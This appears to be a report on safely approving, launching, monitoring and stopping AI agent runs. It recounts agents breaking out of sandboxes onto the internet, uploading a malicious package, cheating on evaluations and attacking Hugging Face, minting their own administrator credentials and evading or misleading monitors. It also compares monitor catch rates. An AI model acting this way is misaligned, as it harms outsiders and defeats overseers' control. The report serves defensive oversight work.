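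Anthropic went much further with its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks, tools and scoring rules it uses to train models. By spring 2026, its staff were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Misconfigurations had also caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April, the company began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it used in production. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before another training run could use it.

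The freeze is more direct evidence for review than a survey, because it uncovered faults that were already in use. It was also expensive and didn't find everything. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss. It suspects that its work on the environments prevented worse incidents. Its own experiment supports this, because a model trained on 80 environments vulnerable to cheating misbehaved more severely in simulations than its ordinary models did. But Anthropic picked those environments for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference the review made to ordinary training.

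### Keeping a run's settings in a file

An organization can review agent runs much as it reviews code if it keeps each run's settings in a file under version control, which records every edit and who made it. DORA recommends this for system settings in general, since the same record can show who approved each change. The launch program should read its settings only from that file. Otherwise, a reviewer might approve one set of limits while the run starts with another.

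Before each launch, a program compares the requested settings with the last version that a person approved. The 200 agents that fix bugs in the online shop run every night, so they are well suited to pre-approval as a class, like a standard change. Here is how the comparison might look on the night the team asks for access to the image library's download site, again with invented limits.

| Setting | Approved version | Tonight's request | Result |
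|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Release 4.1, with usual safeguards | Same | Pass |
| Prompt | Template 7, plus a bug report | Same template, new bug reports | Pass |
| Tools | Code editor and command line | Same | Pass |
| Destinations | Package mirror and the shop's code | Same, plus downloads.imagelib.example | Needs approval |
| Credential | Can propose changes but not accept them | Same | Pass |
| Copies | Up to 200 | 160 | Pass |
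| Running time | Up to 4 hours each | 4 hours | Pass |

The program holds the launch while the allowlist's owner reviews the one new line. If the owner doesn't answer in time, the team can remove the line and run the agents with their old access. On most nights the list hasn't changed, so nobody needs to be awake to review it.

The comparison works only if the file specifies an exact version of everything the run depends on, including services. If it names the "latest" model or container, the run can change completely while the file stays the same. Similarly, if an engineer lets the package mirror fetch files from any website, agents can get files from any website through it, but their own file still lists the same mirror. The file should therefore also name a specific version of the mirror's settings.

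The program should always compare each run with the version that a person approved, not with the previous night's run, because small increases add up. If it allowed 10% more agents than the night before, a team could go from 200 agents to 428 in eight nights without anyone's approval.

Part of the prompt has to vary because every bug report is different. A report from the public might contain malicious instructions, so approving the template doesn't make the whole prompt safe. The limits on tools, destinations and credentials have to hold even if the agent follows those instructions.

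### Which changes should end an approval?

An organization needs a list of changes that take a run out of its pre-approved class. The following would cover most runs.

| Change | Why someone should look again |
|---|---|
| New model | It may use existing access in ways that earlier models didn't |
| New prompt | It may omit a limit or set a task the agent can't complete as intended |
| New tool | It may be dangerous in combination with the tools already approved |
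| New destination | It may accept posts or forward requests elsewhere |
| New credential | The agent may be able to do more at the same destinations |
| Reduced safeguards | Evidence from earlier runs with full safeguards may no longer apply |
| More copies | Rare failures become more likely, and agents have more chances to share information |
| Longer running time | The agent has longer to look for a way around an obstacle |

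The first row would have helped AISI, which admitted that it hadn't revisited its judgment on internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its July test was a routine evaluation. A program comparing the settings with those of an earlier test would have highlighted the new model but not the open internet connection, which wasn't new. A reviewer who looked only at the highlighted line could easily have approved the test. A new model should therefore reopen the whole approval, including permissions that nobody has asked to change.

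Runs should have a firm limit on length, for safety as well as cost. In Anthropic's incident with the malicious Python package, Mythos 5 uploaded the package at around its 1,400th action, so a limit of 1,000 actions would have ended the run first. Such a limit will also stop some agents that are making legitimate progress on a hard task, so a team should be able to request more time, preferably with a summary of the agent's work so far.

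A comparison at launch can't detect later changes. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of its test. As Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold*, Alabi argues that an agent can gain new abilities during a long task, and that after each such change somebody should look again at its abilities and tools and decide whether to let it go on. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the package service, but their settings file, if they had one, would have stayed the same.

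A person can't reassess every run in a batch of thousands each time an agent installs a new tool. A live monitor could pause a run when the agent obtains a credential or reaches a system outside the approved settings, and alert someone who can decide what happens next. Any such event should also suspend the pre-approved class, so that the next night's batch doesn't start under the same assumptions. An expiry date on the approval would catch slower changes, such as a website adding a public comment form.

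Changes that only reduce access can usually take effect immediately, with review afterwards. This gives staff a quick way to respond to an emergency without creating a loophole for teams that want more access in a hurry. But staff should pause the run first, because an agent that suddenly loses a file or website it needs may look for another way to get it, as OpenAI's agents did in May.

### Will teams go around the review?

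The main objection to change review is that slow approval encourages people to avoid it. A team that expects to wait two weeks for each new destination has good reason to request twenty at once, including some it may never need. It might also describe a new run as a small variation on an old one, or launch it from a personal account that nobody monitors. DORA cites research from an MIT project that found employees turned to unauthorized AI tools when their company's official ones disappointed them. Those employees were avoiding poor tools rather than slow reviews, but the temptation is similar.

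DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, warns against treating all changes alike and against adding approvals after every failure. It recommends making the ordinary procedure fast enough to use in an emergency. An organization could track how many launches need a person's approval and how long those launches wait. If the waits grow, it should expect more attempts to get around the procedure.

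It can also make those attempts harder. Every agent needs access to a model, so the service that runs the model can refuse any launch without an approved settings file. Anthropic is building a narrower control to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new ones. But a control on the company's own service can't stop somebody from using another company's model.

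Those who favor stricter review reply that agents can cause harm that is much harder to reverse than a failed software release. A team can often restore the previous version of an app within an hour, but it can't make a stranger forget a threatening message, and deleting a malicious package from a registry doesn't remove it from the computers that have installed it. DORA's failure rate also doesn't measure severity, so a broken button and a break-in at another company would each count as one failure.

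This also limits the value of gradual rollout. Starting 10 of the 200 agents first is an easy way to find common faults, such as a prompt that makes the task impossible. But if one run in a thousand does something harmful, the first 10 have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Even if one of them does reveal it, an outsider may already have been hurt.

Suppose a review costs $200 in staff time and delay, and lowers the chance of a harmful run from 1% to 0.5%. If the harm would cost $5,000 to undo, the review saves an average of $25 and isn't worth doing. If the harm would cost another company $1 million, the review saves an average of $5,000. The argument from irreversible harm is strong, but it depends on review reducing the risk, and higher stakes don't make approval more useful if reviewers can't recognize a dangerous run.

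The sensible compromise is to let a program approve nearly all launches that stay within their old limits, and to reserve slower human review for changes that could let an agent do lasting harm to outsiders. The shop's agents could get a new code editor after a quick check by a colleague. Letting them comment on strangers' projects should require a longer review by someone who knows enough about agents to see what might go wrong.

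## Does a second approver catch what the first one misses?

A company that saves human review for its riskiest runs may also want two people to approve each one. Under two-person approval, the requester can count as one of the two, so in practice an engineer often makes the request and one colleague approves it, which gives the run only one outside check.

Requiring a second approver guards against three problems. A rogue employee has to fool or recruit a colleague to launch a harmful run. Somebody who steals an engineer's account can request a launch but can't approve it. And if an engineer misreads a setting, a colleague may notice.

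Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the documentation for a cloud data service, focuses on stolen accounts. An attacker could use one administrator's account to turn off login protections or disable the keys to a company's encrypted data. In its dual authorization control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion less likely. NIST also tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two people when safety depends on an immediate response. One person should therefore be able to stop a run, even if restarting it takes two.

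Even an inattentive approver may deter a rogue employee, who can't count on the inattention and leaves a record by asking for approval. Someone making an honest mistake isn't deterred, because they don't know they are doing anything wrong, so the approver has to spot the mistake. The human causes of the 2026 incidents were mistakes, and the two-approver rule depends most on how well people review in such cases.

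Separation of duties, which people often confuse with two-person approval, divides functions among different people or roles. In the NIST control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, for example, the staff who administer access don't also run the audits. A risky run needs both separation of duties and two-person approval. Two engineers on the online shop's team could satisfy two-person approval by signing off on each other's network rules. Separation of duties would give those rules to the security team, but one person there might be able to change them alone.

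### How software enforces the rule

Google has published an unusually detailed account of its system, which puts a program called the Tool Proxy between its engineers and its servers. Google added the proxy because some of the engineers' tools can turn off servers, and a command with the wrong scope could accidentally stop several services.

In Google's example, an engineer in an administrators' group sends the proxy a command to stop a job. The proxy logs the request, checks that the engineer belongs to the group, and waits for someone in a second group, the administrators' leads, to approve. It then runs the command and returns the result. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies, so an engineer can't normally skip approval.

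The Tool Proxy is part of a wider project to keep people from changing live systems by hand. Google estimates that the project could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. That figure also includes the benefits of automation and software checks, so it doesn't show how much the second person contributes.

A launch service for agents could work the same way, holding each request until the second person approves that version of the settings file. If nobody answers, the request should expire. In Google Workspace, requests for sensitive administrative actions expire after three days if nobody approves them (Google, 2025).

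*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on Google's methods, describes a weakness in this arrangement. If everyone uses the same kind of centrally managed computer, an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several and so supply both approvals. Google therefore also asks the requester to confirm the request on their phone. This doesn't stop a rogue employee, who would simply confirm it, but combined with a second person's approval it addresses both threats. Requiring a separate phone would also make it harder for an agent working on an engineer's computer to approve its own request.

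### Two people in a pathogen laboratory

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have argued about two-person rules for years. According to a 2008 presentation to the NSABB, a US advisory board on biosecurity, the Defense Department already had such a rule for access to reference stocks. Proposals to extend such rules became more prominent after investigators linked a laboratory worker to the 2001 anthrax attacks.

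Part of the disagreement was about what the rule meant. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) describes several versions of it. In one, borrowed from nuclear weapons work, one person does the task and another only watches. This could in principle add the most security, but laboratory work is visually subtle, so a watcher may not recognize a troubling act. In a more common version, nobody works in the laboratory alone, but the second person is busy with other work. Even a careful observer might miss the theft of a tiny amount, and a single microbe can be enough to start a new culture.

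*Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues, 2009) reports objections to a two-person rule from the directors of all the major US laboratories at the highest containment level. The directors argued that an observer would distract the worker, add pressure to finish quickly, and face unnecessary danger. They preferred video cameras. The directors weren't neutral, because they would have had to staff the rule, but the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, also thought it had too many disadvantages to be standard practice. The board also found cameras ineffective as laboratories were then using them.

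The National Research Council recommended more narrowly that, where a risk assessment calls for it, a person working alone should stay in direct contact with someone who can arrange a rescue. This is mainly a safety measure. For security, the council relied on controlling who gets in.

The military's rule for granting access to dangerous pathogens is closer to approving an AI agent run. The Department of Defense's *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2020) requires two officials to agree before a person gets access to the most dangerous biological agents, including the Ebola virus. One official judges whether the person is reliable enough, and the other judges whether the person is eligible under the rules for all listed pathogens and toxins. Because they answer different questions, the second official has a reason to look at something the first one didn't.

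*Security Plan Guidance* (2020), from the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), has two more practices worth borrowing. A person escorting an unapproved visitor must have no other duties at the time and must know what to look for. The guidance also recommends that two people check pathogen stocks and suggests that each record their own count. If the second person counts before seeing the first person's number, they can't copy it.

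### How much does a second review add?

If 100 requests each contain a fault and each reviewer misses 20% of faults, the first reviewer lets 20 requests through. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, the second lets through 4 of those 20.

Now suppose the second reviewer follows the first in half of all cases, perhaps because the first is more senior. In that half, the miss rate stays at 20%. In the other half it is 4%, so the average is 12%, higher than the 4% most people probably expect from a two-person rule.

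| Reviewers | Faulty requests approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One | 20 |
| Two, fully independent | 4 |
| Two, the second following the first half the time | 12 |
| Two, independent, but each misses 45% because the other is also checking | 20 |
| Two who trust the same false statement about the fault | 100 |

In the fourth row, two reviews give the company only as much protection as one careful review. The last row resembles the runs on Irregular's machines, where Anthropic and its partner held the same false belief about the internet connection.

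A second reviewer also refuses more safe runs. If each wrongly refuses 5% of them, two independent reviewers together refuse almost 10%.

Two ten-minute reviews for each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search would take about 47,000 hours, or roughly 26 years of full-time work for one person. Approvers therefore have to approve classes of runs instead of individual runs. If those runs used 300 different combinations of settings (an invented number), two people could each spend three hours on every combination, for a total of 1,800 hours. The reviews would be far more thorough and take about 4% of the time. But one missed fault would affect an average of 470 runs, so each combination warrants the longer review.

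### Do people read what they approve?

The best evidence comes from coding agents that ask permission before acting. People tire of these prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to an earlier Anthropic figure reported by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

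Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no dangerous effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

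The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since the testers approved about 83% of these commands even early on. Some may have trusted the agent too much (automation bias), and others may not have cared about a project that wasn't theirs. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

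The study also tested people one at a time. If two such reviewers worked independently, they would still approve about 75% of the dangerous commands, so a second approver adds little protection if neither one reads the commands.

One advantage of launch approval over these prompts is that it asks for fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Many of those rejections are probably about the approach rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read plans. Ten-minute reviews of run settings may hold people's attention better than prompts do, but that needs checking.

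A company can test this by planting faulty requests that the launch service would refuse to run even if both people approved them. If an approver misses 10 out of 50, their true miss rate is probably between 11% and 33%. The company should record each person's decision before showing them the other's, so that it can see whether the second approver catches faulty requests the first one missed.

### What should the second approver look at?

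In the risk scheme's example of a hacking test that runs forty copies of a pre-release model, the team's research lead can judge whether the test is worth running, so a second researcher from the same team would add little. A network engineer from another team would be a better second approver, particularly one whose work doesn't depend on the test finishing by Friday.

The engineer also needs a better question than "Is this run OK?", such as "Can anything on this allowlist contact the open internet for the agent?" The engineer can answer that by checking the settings of the proxy and the package mirror, without relying on the team's description. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing commands, that approvers can be much more confident about a narrow, well-defined action than about a broad grant of access.

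An approver who knows the work well may not be independent of it. Barrett and colleagues, advising on who should audit past actions, note that a teammate usually understands why somebody did something but may also be a friend. Google has teammates review emergency access because they notice when a colleague keeps opening things the job doesn't require. It has a central group that can connect small oddities across teams look for outside attackers. Having one approver from inside the team and one from outside would give a launch some knowledge of the work and some independence.

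None of this helps if the second approver feels unable to refuse. An engineer may approve a suspicious request because it came from a manager, or because the requester is standing by their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit some or all approvals. Time pressure can also make refusing harder, which is another reason to let unanswered requests expire.

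It would also help if approving and refusing took the same effort. If refusing requires a written explanation but approving takes one click, tired people will approve. Asking for one sentence with either decision, such as "The mirror can contact only two registries, according to tonight's settings", would make the approver look something up and give others a claim to check.

### Can an AI be one of the two?

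An AI reviewer did far better than the testers on the commands that fooled most of them. The second model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of these 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic sells the product and had reason to want this result, but the gap is too large to dismiss on that basis.

The testers missed 910 dangerous commands, and the AI caught 800 of those. The AI missed 116, and the testers caught 6. Adding the AI to a person would therefore have cut the share of dangerous commands approved from 86% to about 10%, while adding a person to the AI would have cut it only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the AI caught but only 5% of those it missed, so their misses weren't fully independent.

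Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and careful users may have chosen differently from careless ones.

The AI reviewer does worse against attacks designed to fool it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on ordinary work. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one of three would get through. A team that can keep rewording a refused request also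 gets more attempts, so the reviewer should see earlier refusals along with the new version.

An AI reviewer works best when it has a specific comparison to make. At Anthropic, someone once asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A launch reviewer could similarly compare a run's scope statement with its credentials and network rules. It should read the settings themselves, because a persuasive explanation can mislead a model as well as a person. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors in this way.

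Counting the AI as a person creates two problems. A company can't hold it accountable for a bad decision, and a rogue employee who can edit its instructions would control two approvals. The second problem is easier to fix, because the company can put a team that doesn't launch runs in charge of those instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

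For moderately risky runs, one attentive person and an AI reviewer are probably safer than two busy people. For runs that go to the senior group, the company should keep two people and add the AI as a third reviewer who can object.

The organization then has to decide who can overrule an objection. The reviewers at Anthropic who wrongly dismissed a program's warnings about training environments trusted the program too little, which is the reverse of automation bias. If a program flags 90 of 100 flawed environments and people dismiss 20% of those flags, only 72 get fixed. Somebody has to remove the false alarms, or teams will learn to ignore all alarms. But that person shouldn't be waiting for the run to start, and should have to show evidence that the flagged problem isn't there.

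## What should be checked just before launch?

Two careful people can approve the right settings, and the run can still start in an environment that doesn't match them. Anthropic approved sealed exercises, but the machines Irregular supplied were online. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before its agents got out of it. In its technical report, OpenAI warns against establishing a security guarantee only once. Live systems change quickly, and several unrelated changes over a few weeks can create a gap, some made by people who didn't realize security was involved.

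Somebody has to test the machines themselves for this kind of fault, as close to launch as possible. Comparing settings files won't reveal it, because the network can be faulty even when the file is correct.

Anthropic published a list of pre-launch checks on August 31 and asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. Anthropic says it follows them too. The checks cover the sandbox, the task, the prompt and the monitor. A team can work through them in that order and cancel the launch at the first failure.

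### Testing the boundary from inside

Before the agent starts, a small program inside the sandbox should try to connect to places the run isn't supposed to reach. For the forty-copy hacking test, which should run offline, these might include a public website, one of the company's internal servers and another copy's sandbox. All these attempts should fail. The program should also try to connect to the service that runs the model, the only outside connection that Anthropic's practices permit by default. If that fails too, the network may be down, and the other failures don't show that the restrictions work.

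The test result can depend heavily on where the program runs. Of the four incidents that Anthropic analyzed, only the one involving Opus 4.7 began with a direct internet connection from the agent's own container. The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 reached the internet through machines in the exercise, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found there. A test from the agent's starting point alone might have passed in three of the four cases. The tester should repeat it from every machine in the exercise, including the targets, and with every credential the designers planted.

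Even a thorough test covers only the routes someone thought to try. After OpenAI brought its rebuilt package service online on July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so a launch check that repeated those attempts would have passed. Less than two days later, agents were back on the public internet.

Under Anthropic's approach, the model that is about to be tested first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the sandbox has no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This should find more weaknesses than testing a fixed list of connections would, but a model that reports nothing may not have tried very hard. The team can check for this by planting a known weakness in a copy of the sandbox and seeing whether the model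 reports it.

The escape test takes time, so it makes sense to run it before an evaluation begins and again for each new model. The connection test is short enough to repeat for every run. At 30 seconds each, testing all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search would have taken about 1,175 hours of computer time and almost no staff time. Engineers can build the test into the sandbox's setup, so that a replacement sandbox created halfway through a run gets tested too.

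### Making sure the task can be solved

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work. Agents that can't finish a task tend to keep working, which may partly explain the difference.

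ExploitGym suggests that some of its 198 unsolved tasks may be impossible, but others may only be too hard for the models that have tried them. Dropping all of them would remove the tasks that could best show whether a new model is stronger than its predecessors.

If a task has a known solution, its author or a script can carry out that solution in the launch environment with only the agent's tools and credentials, and should confirm that the scoring program accepts the answer. This check would have exposed the spreadsheet task whose files OpenAI's agent couldn't open in May. If nobody knows a solution, the team should compensate with a shorter time limit and stricter isolation.

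The team also needs to know what the task's designers intended. In the Mythos 5 incident, a document in the exercise mentioned a software package that didn't exist on the real PyPI, which prompted the model's upload. In September, Anthropic still wasn't sure whether the designers had meant the model to try something like that.

Before launch, somebody should confirm that the targets will outlast the run's time limit and that the quit command ends a run. The internal research model's target was set to run for only 24 hours. When the target shut down, the model went looking for it and ended up on the real internet. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognized the problem and tried to quit, but the quit command failed because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

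An option to quit works best if the agent has it from the start. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was down. In replays that began later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

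Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, didn't know they had finished. They had already found the correct answers by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the evaluation also checked how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check this, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. A firm time limit would have been safer than telling the agents this, which would have encouraged more cheating.

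Both companies also train models to stop when a task is broken. Anthropic left early versions of this training out of the final Mythos 5, partly because employees found the model more usable without it, and now considers that decision a mistake. An approver can't tell from a model's name alone how readily it will stop, which is a good reason to check beforehand that the task isn't broken.

### Writing the scope as an instruction

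The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents made a false claim about internet access and put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, with the boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A false claim of this kind gives the agent a reason to treat real websites as part of a simulation, while an instruction still applies if the network boundary fails.

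Anthropic's replays support this advice, at least for Opus 4.7. The model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A banner on the company's system stating that access wasn't permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

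Mythos 5 was harder to restrain. It never stopped without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When Anthropic inserted that reminder at the very end of the model's input, the model stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% when one turn followed the reminder and 40% when three did.

These replays began when the model was already close to doing harm, so the figures may understate how well a limit works when it applies from the outset. But such a limit won't always be enough. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in most runs despite that limit. A rule at the top of the prompt may also be hundreds of turns back by the time the agent might break it, so the harness could repeat the scope during the run, for example whenever the agent is about to contact a new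 system.

For the forty-copy hacking test, the scope statement might read as follows:

> Attack only the three machines listed below. Do not contact any other system, even if you can reach it or it seems to be part of the exercise. You should not access the internet or contact any person. If a target stops responding or the task looks impossible, use the quit command and explain why. You will not lose points for quitting.

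The second sentence guards against Opus 4.7's mistake of treating a real company as part of the exercise. The tester should also look up the name of every invented company, web address and software package before launch. The tester must remove any name that belongs to somebody real, or that a stranger or the agent could register.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside the task during ExploitGym. When the model ran with the harness and prompt from ChatGPT or Codex, the rate could drop to less than 1% of what it was with the plainer prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

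OpenAI gives the ratio but not the rates, and it describes the Codex experiments as preliminary. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the results don't show which mattered more. Still, even a much smaller effect would justify adding a few lines to a prompt. A tester who worries that a product's prompt will lower the model's score can run some of the tasks with and without it and compare the results.

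Just before launch, a program should compare the approved scope statement with the full prompt the model will receive. Harnesses often assemble prompts from several pieces, and one may still contain the old claim that there is no internet access.

### Confirming that the monitor works

Before July, OpenAI's monitors read its models' written reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding, but not in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In a retrospective test, OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

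OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its stronger Astra models, the rule covers every use with tools. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had earlier paused access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in unexpected ways. The company added monitoring of whole runs, among other changes, before restoring limited access.

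One weakness of OpenAI's rule is that less capable models can also cause trouble. The false police tip came from Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which a threshold like OpenAI's would probably have left out. A rule based on what the run can reach would have covered it.

In an outside review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the company's monitoring coverage as of July 21. A company-wide monitoring rule therefore doesn't prove that a particular run has a working monitor, so the launch check should test the monitor directly. A program can send a harmless but forbidden request through the harness, as if the agent had made it. The monitor should block the request, end the trial run and alert the person on call, who must acknowledge the alert before the real run can start.

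That person should be a named individual, since everyone on a team may assume that someone else is watching the shared inbox. A 34-hour run, like Anthropic's longest, needs five eight-hour shifts, and the launch record should name someone for each.

The choice of monitor also matters. Anthropic tested several kinds on the records of its first three incidents.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
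|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitor built for evaluations | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Missed, with about 1% of actions flagged | Caught, with about 50% flagged | Caught, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The offline results are more surprising than those of the live monitor, which had the benefit of hindsight. When researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the share of its actions that the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. By contrast, the monitor flagged nothing in the research model's actions and caught the run only through the model's reasoning.

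For a high-risk run, the team should use two copies of the monitor, one that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, and respond to an alert from either. This will cause more false alarms, but relying on reasoning alone may become riskier, because OpenAI has found that its Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

The filters on Anthropic's released models can't replace a monitor in a hacking test. They would have blocked all three runs almost immediately, but probably because the prompts described a hacking exercise, and they would block a legitimate test for the same reason.

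### When a partner runs the machines

After the incidents on Irregular's machines, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. This is a good attitude, but engineers at the partner company still need to know whether they are responsible for running the isolation test before launch.

Anthropic's August practices give most of the checks to the partner, which is reasonable because the partner controls the machines. However, the published practices don't require the partner to send Anthropic the results, so Anthropic could again rely on a statement that nobody has verified. A written agreement should assign each check to a named person and require that person to give the other company evidence that it was done. The work could be divided as follows.

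| Check | Partner | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Tests every machine before each batch and sends the log | Withholds the model until it has read the log |
| Task | Carries out the intended solution and lists any tasks without one | Decides whether to run the listed tasks |
| Scope | Lists the targets and looks up every invented name | Approves the list and checks the final prompt |
| Monitoring | Watches the network traffic | Watches the model's reasoning and requested actions |
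| Person on call | Names someone who can shut down the machines | Names someone who can cut off the model |

The laboratory can enforce its side of the arrangement because the model runs on its servers and the agent needs the model for every step. If there is no isolation log, the laboratory can refuse to start the run. It can also read everything the model writes, but it can't see the traffic on the partner's machines, so the two companies have to split the monitoring.

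The agreement also has to define its terms. "No internet access" could mean that the agent's own container has no connection or that no machine in the exercise has one, and the research model reached the internet because only the first was true. Stating the test itself is clearer: "An attempt to reach the open internet must fail from every machine, including the targets, and with every credential in the exercise." The partner should repeat the test and send a new log whenever it replaces a machine or changes the network.

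A log can also be wrong, for example if the testing program has stopped working and records a pass every time. The two companies can check for this by occasionally opening a connection while no agent is running and seeing whether the log shows a failure.

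## Who can stop a run, and how quickly?

The launch record names someone who can shut the run down, but whether that person could do it in the middle of the night depends on what the stop button controls. An agent run has parts in several places, so stopping it usually takes several mechanisms. The operator can end the process, cut the network, revoke the run's credentials, or refuse further calls to the model.

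### What keeps going after a stop

Ending the process shuts down the harness or the sandbox. If the operator kills only the sandbox, the run may carry on, because some services, such as Anthropic's hosted one, automatically replace a failed sandbox. Anything the agent has started on another machine also keeps running.

Cutting the network at the proxy blocks new outgoing requests, but the agent can still run commands inside the sandbox, including ones that delete files. Tools that reach outside services by another route, such as a credential vault's own proxy, need to be cut off separately.

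Revoking a run's credentials makes services reject its keys, but it doesn't affect accounts the agent opened for itself or keys it found elsewhere. OpenAI had a worse version of this problem on July 19, when agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to make themselves new administrator credentials. Revoking such credentials one at a time is futile because the agents can make more. Responders have to replace the key that signs them.

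Refusing model calls, which leaves the agent unable to choose a next step, is usually the best mechanism to use first. It works on every copy at once, even on a partner's machines, and agents that have taken over a sandbox probably don't control the service that runs the model. But a program the agent has already launched can keep running without the model. During the July break-in, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds, according to OpenAI. With the model cut off, that program could have gone on checking, and any other agent that knew how to use it could have done so.

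Even if all four mechanisms work, they can't reverse what the run has already done.

| What the run left | Who can remove it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A published file or package | The site that hosts it | Copies that people have downloaded |
| An account on an outside site | The site | Whatever other people did in response to its posts |
| A message to a person | Nobody, once the person has read it | The person's belief in it, until somebody corrects it |
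| A submitted form | The office that received it | Any action the office has taken |
| Accounts and programs on the operator's own systems | The operator | Anything the responders didn't find |

The last row can involve a lot of work. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of containers, all created by agents. OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, which was slower but didn't depend on having found every account.

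Cleaning up outside the company is harder because the operator needs other people's help and has to know whom to ask. The proxy can help by keeping a separate list of every request that might have changed something outside, such as an upload or a form submission. Responders should save the logs and freeze the sandbox before they delete anything. When OpenAI took its compromised package service offline on July 5, it preserved the service's storage, which investigators could then examine.

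### How much can happen in half an hour?

Suppose the online shop's 200 agents each make six tool calls a minute. That is 1,200 calls a minute, or 36,000 in half an hour. Most would be routine, such as opening a file, but if one in 10,000 were harmful, the agents would make three or four harmful calls in that half hour on average.

Stopping a run involves noticing a problem, deciding what to do, and waiting for the stop to take effect, and these steps can take very different amounts of time. Within minutes of the July 28 alert, the team running AISI's test began reviewing the agent's activity, and it found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI then stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

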